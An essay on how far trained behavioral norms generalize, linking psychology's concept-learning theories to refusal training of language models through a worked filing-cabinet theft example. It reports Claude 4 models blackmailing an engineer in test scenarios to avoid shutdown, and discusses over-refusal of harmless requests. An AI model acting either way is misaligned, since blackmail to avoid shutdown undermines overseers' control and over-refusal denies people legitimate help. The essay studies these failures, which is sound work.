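# How far should a behavioral norm generalize from a handful of training examples?

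## What does it mean for a norm to reach too far or not far enough?

A behavioral norm is a standard of conduct that somebody wants a learner to follow, such as "do not help with theft". The learner may be a child, a new employee, a dog or a computer program. Norms are usually taught at least partly by example, and a teacher can show only a few of the situations in which the norm will later matter. The learner has to generalize, which means applying what it learned from those examples to new situations. A dog taught to come to its owner's whistle has generalized too far if it comes running at any high-pitched noise, and not far enough if it comes only in the garden where it was trained.

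Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have both faults. Developers train these models, largely by example, to refuse certain requests. The models then refuse some harmless requests and comply with some that the training should have taught them to refuse.

### How a language model gets its norms

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run a neural network through an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. They don't yet train it to behave in a particular way. But the writing is full of norms, in statutes, advice columns, crime novels and forum arguments, and to predict it well the network has to learn a good deal about what people count as theft and how they respond to it.

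A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, since it may well continue a question with five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. They can use demonstrations, which pair each request with a good answer, and train the model to make that answer more probable. Or they can use rewards, where the model writes its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the make-up of training refusals affects a model, lists these as the common routes to safety training, which aims to produce a model that rejects harmful requests and stays useful for everything else.

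Refusal of harmful requests is the plainest case of a trained norm. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write out the quantity that such training tries to make small. In words it is:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

When the training uses demonstrations, the loss on a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted answer. For a wanted refusal, the loss is about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 at 0.9. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily refusals count relative to helpful answers in the total loss, and at α = 1 only refusals count. The total includes only requests on the developer's list, so two models can reach the same low loss and still respond quite differently to a new question.

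A short list can nonetheless change a model a great deal. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow task often damages its safety behavior, and *DataRx* (2026) describes how a few safety examples can undo much of the damage. The paper's explanation is that this late stage of training mostly shapes behavior and teaches little knowledge. The model already knows what burglary is, so the examples only have to change what it does when someone asks for help with one. This conjecture would explain why a few examples can have wide effects, including unwanted ones.

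The large developers no longer rely on lists of requests and refusals alone. Anthropic has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, explaining how its model Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude criticizes and revises its own answers against those principles during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains the model first on documents about the constitution, then on demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and then on a varied set of exercises with rewards. This material is much richer than a list of refusals, but it is still finite, and the model will meet situations it doesn't cover.

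### The two errors

The scope of a norm is the set of situations it applies to. The boundary is the line the learner actually draws between situations where it applies the norm and those where it doesn't. A positive example is a training case inside the scope, such as a harmful request paired with a refusal, and a negative example is one outside it, such as a harmless request paired with a helpful answer.

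A learner whose boundary takes in situations outside the scope over-generalizes. One whose boundary leaves out situations inside the scope under-generalizes, and the same learner can do both at once in different places. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse help with theft and to help with everything else:

| | The model applies the norm (refuses) | The model does not apply the norm (helps) |
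| --- | --- | --- |
| **The norm should apply** | Correct: it refuses to explain how to steal papers from an office filing cabinet | Under-generalization: it explains how to get into a stranger's parked car and take the laptop on the seat |
| **The norm should not apply** | Over-generalization: it refuses to tell an office manager how to open her own cabinet after losing the key | Correct: it explains how to choose a good lock for a cabinet |

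The most common over-generalization of safety training is refusing a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal or false refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a running program written in the Python language but looks like a question about killing an animal. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists problems other than outright refusal: needless warnings, unrequested moral lectures, and watered-down help that the model passes off as its best.

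Under-generalization is harder to spot because it stays hidden until a case comes up that the training didn't cover. Anthropic found an example in its Claude 4 models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When testers gave the models tools and had them act as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes took grossly unethical actions. In one scenario, they blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because the lessons from conversations had not carried over and the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. They had also considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such conduct.

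A developer can easily eliminate either error by ignoring the other, since a model would never help a thief if it refused everything and never insult an office manager if it refused nothing. A score for one kind of error is therefore not very informative by itself, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit across several model families, measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together. Askell and colleagues reject the idea that refusal is the cautious default for a developer in doubt, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", since the person turned away loses something too.

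### Why the examples leave the scope open

One of the training requests that Xue and colleagues discuss asks how to force open a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal the confidential papers inside. Imagine that a developer shows a model this request together with a refusal, and nothing else. The developer had some norm in mind. The model has only the one case, and many norms fit it. Each candidate scope that a learner might consider is a hypothesis, and three of them are enough to show the difficulty:

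| Hypothesis | Stealing from the office filing cabinet | Breaking into a parked car | Asking how a locksmith opens a door for an owner who has lost the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No help with office theft" | refuse | help | help |
| "No help getting into property without permission" | refuse | refuse | help |
| "No talk of opening locked things" | refuse | refuse | refuse |

All three give the right answer on the training case. Their answers differ on the car and the locksmith, and nothing in the training case favors one answer over another.

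More examples of the same sort do not help the developer choose among the three hypotheses. A refused request about stealing from a locked desk drawer at work, or from the safe in the manager's room, fits all three as well as the filing cabinet request did. The developer needs examples on which the hypotheses disagree. Adding a refused request about breaking into a car rules out "no help with office theft". Also adding an answered question about the locksmith rules out "no talk of opening locked things", which leaves only "no help getting into property without permission".

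Two well-chosen cases were enough to identify the scope only because the list had three entries. A learner faces a far longer list. Suppose requests differ in just four yes-or-no features: whether the request concerns an office, whether something is locked, whether the person has permission, and whether the person means to take anything. These features combine into 16 kinds of request. A scope can include or exclude each kind separately, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible scopes. The refused filing-cabinet request eliminates the half that exclude its kind, and 32,768 remain. The model should refuse the car request under exactly half of those and help under the other half. After ten examples of ten different kinds, 64 scopes remain, and they still split evenly on each of the six kinds that the model has not seen.

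The count is the same whichever examples the developer picks. A learner that treated every scope as equally plausible would learn nothing about a new kind of request until it saw an example of that kind. To generalize, a learner must treat some scopes as more plausible than others before it sees any examples, and theories of concept learning express this preference as probabilities.

Most of the 65,536 scopes are absurd, such as "refuse thefts from offices and lawful visits to unlocked sheds", but recognizing this takes knowledge that the examples do not contain. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his book *The Concept of Law*, gives the example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand, take the hat off slowly,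 or put it under the seat. Hart has him ask, "What precisely is it about his conduct that is to be my guide?" Hart says the boy usually gets it right because he has common sense and some idea of what adults care about. A language model relies on what it learned in pretraining, which may closely resemble common sense in familiar situations and resemble it less elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is a near miss, a negative example that differs from a positive one only in the feature that matters. Xue and colleagues produced something close to one when they had a model rewrite the filing-cabinet request without its harmful content. The new request is for a legal and secure way to get into a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office, and the right response is to help. But the rewriting also removed the word "locked", so a model could learn to refuse the original and help with the new version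 while still following the rule "no talk of opening locked things". A cleaner near miss would keep the lock and change only the permission, as when the owner of the cabinet has lost her key.

The learner might also infer something other than a norm about requests. Askell and colleagues give the example of training a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and that conclusion would affect its behavior well beyond emotional conversations. They present this as a risk, not a result, but it adds considerably to the list of hypotheses. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its public statement of intended behavior, describes the general problem that a model can give the right outputs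 in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

### How far a norm will reach, and how far it should

A model might learn the norm "no help with office theft" from its training examples and then explain how to break into a car. The norm fits all the examples, and the answer doesn't violate it, so we can call the answer an error only if we know the developer intended a broader norm.

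An experimenter can measure how far a learner extends a norm by showing it some examples, presenting new cases and counting how often it applies what it learned. These counts can't determine how far the learner should extend the norm, which depends on the norm's intended scope and on how much harm each error does. For example, a locksmith who is wrongly turned away may lose a few minutes, while the victim of a burglary loses much more.

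Developers have begun to publish what they intend, partly for this reason. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its constitution. A written target also lets developers measure the gap between intention and behavior. When OpenAI tested its models against its specification, the later GPT-5 models, since superseded, scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

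A sufficiently capable model can sometimes work out a norm's intended scope for itself. For example, a model that has absorbed a large share of human writing can guess that a developer who refuses to help rob a filing cabinet objects to the robbery, not to filing cabinets. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but holds that intelligence does not tell a model how to trade off values that people disagree about.

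Sometimes the makers of a norm have not settled whether it should cover a case. Hart imagines a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. Its makers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The makers never weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet, so their aim does not yet cover the case, and somebody has to decide. The filing-cabinet norm also leaves cases undecided, such as an employee who needs a contract from a colleague's locked drawer while the colleague is in hospital, or a stranger who wants a general lesson in picking locks. On the lock-picking case, Askell and colleagues regard a locksmith who breaks into a house as more culpable than one who teaches a class to somebody who later breaks into a house, though they think both did wrong in some sense. This comparison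 does not settle whether a model should teach the class, so a developer who wants the boundary in a particular place must first choose that place.

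## How far should a learner extend a concept from a few positive examples?

A developer who has chosen a boundary still has to get the learner to find it, and a single refused request about a filing cabinet is consistent with thousands of possible boundaries. Psychologists have long studied the same problem with simpler material. A child who hears an animal called a dog has to work out which other animals are dogs. A pigeon fed for pecking at a green light may or may not peck at a yellowish one. In theories of concept learning, researchers try to work out how far a sensible learner would extend a concept after seeing a few positive examples.

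### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization follows the same law in every intelligent creature. The law uses a "psychological space" in which things that a learner finds similar lie close together. Under this law, the chance that a learner extends what it has learned from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so each further step multiplies the chance by about the same fraction. If the chance is 0.5 at one step, it is about 0.25 at two and 0.13 at three. Psychologists call this curve a generalization gradient.

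Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarize the reasoning behind the law. Suppose an animal has eaten a berry and found it good. It assumes that the berry belongs to a "consequential" region of the space, where everything has the same consequence, here being good to eat. It knows that the region includes this berry, but not the region's location, size or shape. A second berry is good to eat if the region includes it too.

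A single dimension is enough to show how the curve arises. Let the berries differ only in color, which we can measure along a line, and let the region be an interval of length L that includes the first berry. If we slide the interval through all the positions it could have, a second berry at distance d falls inside it in a fraction 1 − d/L of them, or in none if d is larger than L. The animal doesn't know L, so it averages over the possibilities. If lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 are equally likely, the averages are:

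| Distance from the first berry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the second berry is good | 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The chance drops quickly at first, because the small regions end a short distance away, and then more slowly, because only the large regions extend further. Shepard found that many different assumptions about the regions lead to nearly the same curve.

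Shepard's evidence came from experiments with geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colors, the last in pigeons as well as people. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees also fit the law when they generalize about distance and direction from a landmark. But most of these experiments used small sets of artificial stimuli, and *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* notes that Shepard's data record how often people confuse two items. Mistaking one color for another is different from deciding that both have some other property.

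In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues used photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables, and asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal is to have a certain enzyme if another has it. They combined the 390,819 answers with 214,200 older ratings of how similar the pictures were. An exponential decline with distance fitted the judgments well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between curve and data after a correction for noise. They computed the distances from the same judgments, but the method assumes only that similarity falls with distance, not that the fall is exponential. Ratings of similarity were an imperfect guide to whether people expected two things to share a property, with a correlation of 0.71 for animals and only 0.36 for vegetables.

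### What further examples add

Shepard's law deals with one known case and one new case. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his reasoning to several examples with a Bayesian theory, which treats learning as updating probabilities. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, illustrates the main new idea with a marble example taken from earlier work. Bag A holds a red and a green marble, and bag B holds a red, a green and a yellow one. Somebody draws four times from one of the bags, putting the marble back each time, and gets red, green, red, green. Either bag could produce this sequence, but bag A does so with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 and bag B with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. If the bags were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it was bag A is now 84%, because bag B would probably have produced a yellow marble by now.

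Candidate scopes work like the bags. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, which is how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. The learner then assumes that the examples came at random from inside the true concept, an assumption called strong sampling. Under a hypothesis that covers 50 cases, any particular case had a 1 in 50 chance of turning up as an example, and n particular cases had a chance of (1/50)ⁿ. So, after n examples:

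weight of a hypothesis = prior × (1/size)ⁿ if it contains all the examples, and 0 if it does not

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of each hypothesis. The chance that a new case belongs to the concept is the total probability of the hypotheses that include that case. Each hypothesis either includes a case or excludes it, but the average over many hypotheses can fall off gradually, as it did for the berries.

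The factor (1/size)ⁿ is the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain weight with every example. Suppose a new clerk sees the finance office pay three claims between £20 and £30 without asking for a receipt. Perhaps it does this for any claim in that range, which is £10 wide. Or perhaps the true range is £17.50 to £32.50, which is £15 wide. More generally, let the examples span a range s and let the larger range extend d beyond it in total, so that its size is s + d. The likelihood of the examples under the larger range, relative to the smaller, is

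(1/(s + d))ⁿ ÷ (1/s)ⁿ = (s/(s + d))ⁿ = (1/(1 + d/s))ⁿ

With s = 10 and d = 5, this comes to 0.67 after one claim in the narrower range, 0.30 after three and 0.02 after ten. The clerk has seen nothing that contradicts the wider range, but if the office also paid claims of £18 or £32 without a receipt, ten claims in a row would be unlikely to all fall in the narrower one.

Under this formula, more examples within the same range should tighten the learner's boundary, because n goes up, while more varied examples should widen it, because s goes up. If the three claims had run from £20 to £60, the same £5 extension would have had a relative likelihood of 0.70 instead of 0.30.

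When examples vary along more than one dimension, the learner should generalize furthest along the dimensions on which they vary most. Suppose the time between the trip and the claim also varied by two days across the three claims. The scope is now a rectangle, £10 by two days. Extending it by £5 makes it 1.5 times as large, while extending it by five days makes it 3.5 times as large. After three claims, the likelihoods of these larger scopes relative to the original are 0.30 and 0.02. The clerk therefore has fairly little reason to think that a £32 claim needs a receipt, but a good deal of reason to think that a late claim might.

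### The filing cabinet again

Suppose a model can get only a finite list of requests, and the three hypotheses about the filing-cabinet norm cover different numbers of them. "No help with office theft" covers 10 requests, "no help getting into property without permission" covers those 10 and 40 more, and "no talk of opening locked things" covers those 50 and 150 more. If all three start with the same prior, then after one refused request for help with an office theft, their weights are in the ratio 1/10 to 1/50 to 1/200, or 20 to 4 to 1.

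| | One office theft | Three office thefts | Two office thefts and a car break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "no help with office theft" (10 requests) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Probability of "no help getting into property without permission" (50) | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "no talk of opening locked things" (200) | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| **Chance that the norm covers a car break-in** | 0.20 | 0.008 | 1 |
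| **Chance that the norm covers the locksmith question** | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

After one example, the learner already leans towards the narrowest norm but leaves a one-in-five chance that the correct norm also covers the car. Two more office thefts nearly remove that chance, even though all three hypotheses still fit the examples. A developer who wanted the middle norm and kept adding office thefts as a precaution would teach the learner to help with car break-ins.

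The last column shows a better use of three examples. The car break-in eliminates the narrowest hypothesis, and the size principle then favors the middle one over the widest by 64 to 1. The learner becomes nearly certain that the norm doesn't cover the locksmith question, without ever having seen a locksmith question. Eliminating the widest hypothesis outright would require a negative example, but well-spread positive examples nearly rule it out if the learner assumes strong sampling.

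All this depends on the priors, which I set equal only to keep the arithmetic simple.

A learner with some common sense might initially consider the middle norm ten times as plausible as either of the others, since people who object to theft seldom object only to theft in offices. After one example of office theft, the middle norm would still be the most probable, at 0.66. After three, the narrow norm would have a probability of 0.93. Each additional office theft multiplies the odds of the narrow norm over the middle one by five, so a handful of similar examples outweighs even a strong prior.

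A learner using the size principle still needs prior preferences. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out that if every possible set of cases were equally plausible, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples. If the 65,536 scopes counted earlier are all equally plausible, each of the other 15 kinds of request has a 0.47 chance of falling under the norm after one refused request. After three refused requests of the same kind, that chance falls to 0.38 for all 15, so the learner becomes more cautious about every other kind equally.

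### Do people generalize this way?

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested the theory with a number game. He told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers up to 100, showed them one or four of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. Researchers have since tried the game on language models too.

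After a single example, people consider many rules possible. Given 16, they rated most numbers about equally likely to belong to the concept, with a slight preference for 8 over 9 and for 17 over 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 otherwise. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted numbers of about that size, and their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three outside the range of the examples.

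The size principle explains the sudden confidence. Another of Tenenbaum's sets was 60, 80, 10 and 30. Between 1 and 100 there are 10 multiples of ten, 20 multiples of five and 50 even numbers. After 60 alone, "multiples of ten" has twice the likelihood of "multiples of five" and five times that of "even numbers". After all four examples, these ratios grow to 2⁴ = 16 and 5⁴ = 625. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, many intervals of nearly the same size fit, so none becomes much more probable than the others and the averaged curve stays gradual.

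Tenenbaum compared the full theory with two reduced versions. The full version explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle explained 74%, because it handled single examples well but didn't narrow its predictions enough after four. A version that always used only the smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples explained 47%. These results support the theory, but the sample was only eight people, and Tenenbaum had to supply the 5,083 hypotheses and tune two numbers in the prior himself. The model also needs the prior to give absurd hypotheses little weight. For example, "powers of two except 4 and 32" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 and is smaller than "powers of two", so the size principle favors it by about five to one, but people ignore it because they find it absurd to begin with.

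Xu and Tenenbaum moved to a more natural task, learning words. They showed 22 adults photographs of objects, along with a puppet who spoke a foreign language, and gave them either one or three examples of a new word such as "fep". The adults then picked out the other feps from 24 objects. Three examples could be nearly identical (three Dalmatians), of one everyday kind (three different dogs) or of one broad kind (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). There were matching sets for vegetables and vehicles. In a second experiment, 36 children aged three and four did the same with toys. The table gives the share of each kind of object that they picked, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles:

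| | Same narrow kind (other Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three near-identical examples | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, three near-identical examples | 83% | 13% | 3% |

After adults saw two more Dalmatians called feps, the rate at which they called a Labrador a fep fell from 76% to 16%, although no one had told them that a Labrador wasn't one. Varied examples led adults to extend the word more broadly. After three different dogs, they picked 91% of the other dogs but only 4% of the other animals. After three different animals, they picked 87% of the other animals.

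One weakness of the adult experiment is that everyone saw the single examples before the sets of three. Somebody who sees one Dalmatian and then three may well wonder what the experimenter intends. The children's experiment avoids this, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three, and the drop from 31% to 13% is in the same direction. The children's other results were mixed. Three different dogs raised their choice of other dogs only to 47%, which was not a reliable increase, though three different animals raised their choice of other animals from 3% to 43%. Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that choosing freely among 24 toys was too hard for children of that age.

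Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for the size principle in people's judgments of how similar two things are. If people weight hypotheses by 1/size, then sharing a rare property should make two things seem more alike than sharing a common one. Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weight of each property from similarity ratings in 32 sets of words, such as birds, tools and professions, and 5 sets of photographs. Rarer properties tended to have larger weights. The average correlation between the number of things that share a property and its weight was −0.43 in one group of word sets, −0.63 in the other and −0.42 for the photographs, and 36 of the 37 sets showed a negative correlation.

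The strength of the effect varied a lot, however, even between two nearly identical sets of fruits, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. The correlations also don't prove that people reason about how the examples were sampled. Peterson and Griffiths cite earlier work in which Navarro and Perfors derived the same relation between size and weight without random sampling, by assuming that people look for properties that only closely similar things share. The word-learning experiments are therefore better evidence that people narrow a concept as they see more examples.

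### When more examples widen the boundary

A rival family of theories predicts the reverse. In an exemplar model, the learner stores every example it has seen and compares a new case with each of them. The best known is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986, which takes Shepard's exponential curve as the measure of similarity and adds up the similarities:

support for a category = sum of e^(−λ × distance) over all its stored examples

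Here λ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The chance of putting a new case in category A is the support for A divided by the total support for all the categories. Suppose the new case has a similarity of 0.1 to each of four examples of A and four examples of B. Each category then has a support of 0.4, so the chance of choosing A is one half. Eight more examples of A at the same similarity raise its support to 1.2 and the chance to 0.75. If there is only one category, the model compares that category's support with a fixed threshold, and extra examples have the same effect. On this theory, a learner extends refusal further after seeing twelve refused requests than after seeing four. The Bayesian theory with strong sampling predicts the opposite.

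Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found that each theory had support from its own tradition of experiments, and compared the theories directly. They showed people rectangles containing a line, whose position or height determined the category. Some people saw four examples of category A and others saw twelve, spread over the same range. The key test items lay just outside that range.

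In one experiment, 382 people also saw four examples of a category B on the far side of the test items. The eight extra examples of A made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to assign an in-between item to A (95% interval 2.5 to 12.5). When people rated probabilities instead of choosing a category, the increase was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. In another experiment, 300 people saw examples of category A only. There, the eight extra examples made people 13.3 points less likely to accept the same items and lowered their probability ratings by 12.4 points.

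The same eight examples widened the category when learners had a second one to compare it with and narrowed it when they did not. Neither theory in its basic form predicts this reversal. Nosofsky's model can avoid widening in the one-category task if its threshold rises with the number of examples. The Bayesian theory can produce widening in the two-category task if learners stop assuming strong sampling and treat the larger number of A's as a sign that A's are common. But neither theory includes a rule for deciding in advance when to make these changes.

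A third experiment supports the idea that people's beliefs about the source of the examples matter. Hendrickson and colleagues again used two categories and showed two groups the same 16 examples. They told one group that all the examples came at random from a catalogue. This group extended category A further than people who had seen only four A's, and the data favored a difference by 190 to 1. They told the other group that a helpful teacher had picked the eight extra A's, and this group drew the boundary in about the same place as the people who had seen four.

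These results suggest that the filing-cabinet calculation is less general than it seemed. It gave the narrowest norm a probability of 0.99 after three office thefts because the learner saw only refusals and assumed they were a random sample of what the norm covers. Safety training usually mixes refused requests with answered ones, which is closer to the two-category experiment, where more A's pushed the boundary outward. That experiment used lines in rectangles, which are very different from requests for help, so it is only a reason to doubt that more refusals always produce a narrower norm.

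### Which cases are alike?

Tenenbaum and Griffiths claimed that their theory not only fit experiments well but also united two opposed accounts of similarity. In Shepard's account, similarity depends on distance in a space. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's account, it depends on features, so two things are alike if they share many features and differ in few. People's similarity judgments often depend on the direction of the comparison, whereas distance is the same in both directions. Tversky found, for example, that people typically judge Tel Aviv to be more similar to New York than New York is to Tel Aviv. His account allows for this by giving the two cities' features different weights.

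Under the Bayesian theory, a learner can also generalize much more strongly from an outlying case to a central one than the other way. In the filing-cabinet example, if the one refused request is the office theft, the locksmith question has a 0.04 chance of falling under the norm. If the one refused request is the locksmith question, only the widest hypothesis fits, so the office theft is certain to fall under the norm too. For a developer, one harmless request refused by mistake in the training data could therefore extend the norm further than many well-chosen refusals.

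The psychologist Dedre Gentner objects that, as an account of similarity, the formula gets the direction wrong. When people judge how similar Tel Aviv is to New York, New York is the standard of comparison, and its distinctive features count for less than usual. The Bayesian formula counts only the standard's distinctive features, so it predicts the reverse of the preference people normally show.

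Poth criticizes the claim of unification. She accepts that the Bayesian theory explains two patterns of behavior, the exponential gradient and the difference between directions, with one set of assumptions. But she argues that it does not reconcile the two accounts of similarity, because it does not specify what similarity is. A modeler can build the hypotheses from distances, features or something else, and the formula works the same way. She therefore regards the theory as a complement to theories of similarity, not a replacement for them.

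I think this criticism matters a good deal for norms.

The result in the filing-cabinet example depended mostly on the sizes of 10, 50 and 200, which the theory did not supply. Poth notes that researchers disagree about whether to measure a concept's size by the number of things it covers or by the range of properties those things could have. Requests to a language model are even harder to count, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. A learner that groups requests by where the act takes place will also treat a car break-in and an office theft as very different, while one that groups them by whether the owner has agreed will treat them as similar.

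## What do the choice of examples and the use of counterexamples change?

In the filing-cabinet example, the learner saw three refused requests for help with office theft and became almost certain that the norm covered nothing else. It relied on strong sampling, which treats the requests as a random sample of what the norm covers. But a reviewer may instead have labeled whatever requests came in, or a teacher may have chosen them carefully, and the learner should draw a different conclusion in each case.

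### Where the examples came from

The reviewer's method is weak sampling, which *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) defines as picking cases at random from everything there is and then labeling each one as inside or outside the concept. The concept therefore affects only the labels. A morning's requests would have been the same whether the norm was narrow or broad, so the learner can only rule out the hypotheses that get a label wrong, and all the others keep the weight they had before.

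With equal priors, the learner therefore gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of 1/3, whether it has seen one refused office theft or three hundred. Only the broadest hypothesis, "no talk of opening locked things", covers the locksmith question, so the probability that the norm covers it stays at 1/3. The next table compares this learner with the earlier strong-sampling learner.

| Examples seen | Car break-in covered, weak sampling | Locksmith question covered, weak sampling | Car break-in covered, strong sampling | Locksmith question covered, strong sampling |
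| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One refused office theft | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Three refused office thefts | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Two refused office thefts and a refused car break-in | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 |
| The same three and an answered locksmith question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing one office theft with a car break-in rules out the narrowest scope for both learners. Under weak sampling, it also raises the learner's probability of refusing the locksmith question from 0.33 to 0.50, because the two remaining hypotheses now share all the weight. A developer who adds variety only to the refusals could push such a learner towards over-refusal.

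The answered locksmith question immediately rules out the broadest scope under either assumption. This is a large practical advantage of negative examples. An answered question shows a case that the norm doesn't cover, whereas the learner can infer the norm's limits from refusals only if it has a view about how they were chosen.

### A teacher who chooses

Teachers rarely pick examples at random. Shafto and colleagues call the alternative pedagogical sampling: the teacher knows the concept and chooses examples to get it across, and the learner knows that the teacher is doing this. They describe the two sides with a pair of equations:

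chance that a teacher of concept h picks examples d ∝ (learner's probability for h after seeing d)^α

learner's probability for h after seeing d ∝ (chance that a teacher of h picks d) × (prior of h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the examples that work best. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, and as α grows the teacher settles on the best ones. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout. Each equation depends on the other, so they start from random examples and compute the two in turn until the answers stop changing.

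*Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, illustrates the teacher's side with the concept "even number". The lessons {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both consist of even numbers, and a random draw with replacement would produce them equally often. But a learner shown {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is just the number 2. If the numbers run up to 1,000, 500 of them are even, so under strong sampling {2, 2, 2} favors "only the number 2" over "even numbers" by 500³, or 125 million, to one. The lesson {2, 18, 202} rules out "only the number 2" and favors "even numbers" over "all numbers" by 2³, or 8, to one. A teacher following the equation would hardly ever choose {2, 2, 2}.

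The same reasoning applies to the filing cabinet example. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the middle norm, "no help getting into property without permission", with a single refused request. A strong-sampling learner would give this norm a probability of 0.16 after an office theft and 0.80 after a car break-in. With α = 1, the teacher is therefore five times as likely to pick a given request from outside the office as a given office theft. The norm covers 40 requests from outside the office and 10 office thefts, so the teacher picks an office theft about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for a random draw.

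A learner who expects the teacher to choose examples that point to the intended norm infers more from an office theft. After seeing one, it gives the narrowest norm a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.80, since a teacher with a broader norm in mind would probably have chosen a different example. Further rounds of this reasoning bring the probability to 1. An office theft then indicates the narrowest norm and a car break-in the middle one, so a single example is enough. But if a developer picks an office theft only because it came to mind first, a learner who assumes the choice was deliberate will be misled more than one who doesn't.

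Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 students with a rectangle game. The 18 students who began as teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help somebody else guess where it was. After a correction for area, 87% of the points they placed inside lay in the rectangle's corners, and 97% of those they placed outside lay in the band closest to its edge. These choices are hard to explain as random. When shown two points inside the rectangle, students who believed a teacher had chosen them tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. The 29 students who had picked their own points showed no such tendency, but they also saw different points from the others, which weakens the comparison.

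A learner can benefit from examples chosen to teach, even if it doesn't know they were chosen that way. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 58 people crossed a grid of colored tiles, knowing which colors would lose them points. Some played only for points and took short routes. Others knew that a partner would learn from watching them, and they made detours over several safe colors or circled where two safe colors met. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard learning program designed for routes from people playing only for points. The program inferred the colors' values more accurately from the routes meant to teach.

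### Near misses and the edges of a scope

The students in the rectangle game put their negative examples just outside the edge. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used the same idea as the basis for a program he wrote at MIT around 1970, which learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. The program was given a description of an arch, then one of the same blocks with the posts pushed together, labeled as not an arch. It concluded that the posts of an arch must not touch. It could draw this conclusion because the second structure was almost an arch, which Winston called a "near miss." A ball is not an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could not have determined which mattered.

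In Tom Mitchell's work from the late 1970s, a version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples so far. The learner can represent this set by tracking only its most specific and most general hypotheses, because everything between them is also still possible. When a positive example falls outside a most specific hypothesis, the learner has to broaden that hypothesis, and when a negative example falls inside a most general one, the learner has to narrow it.

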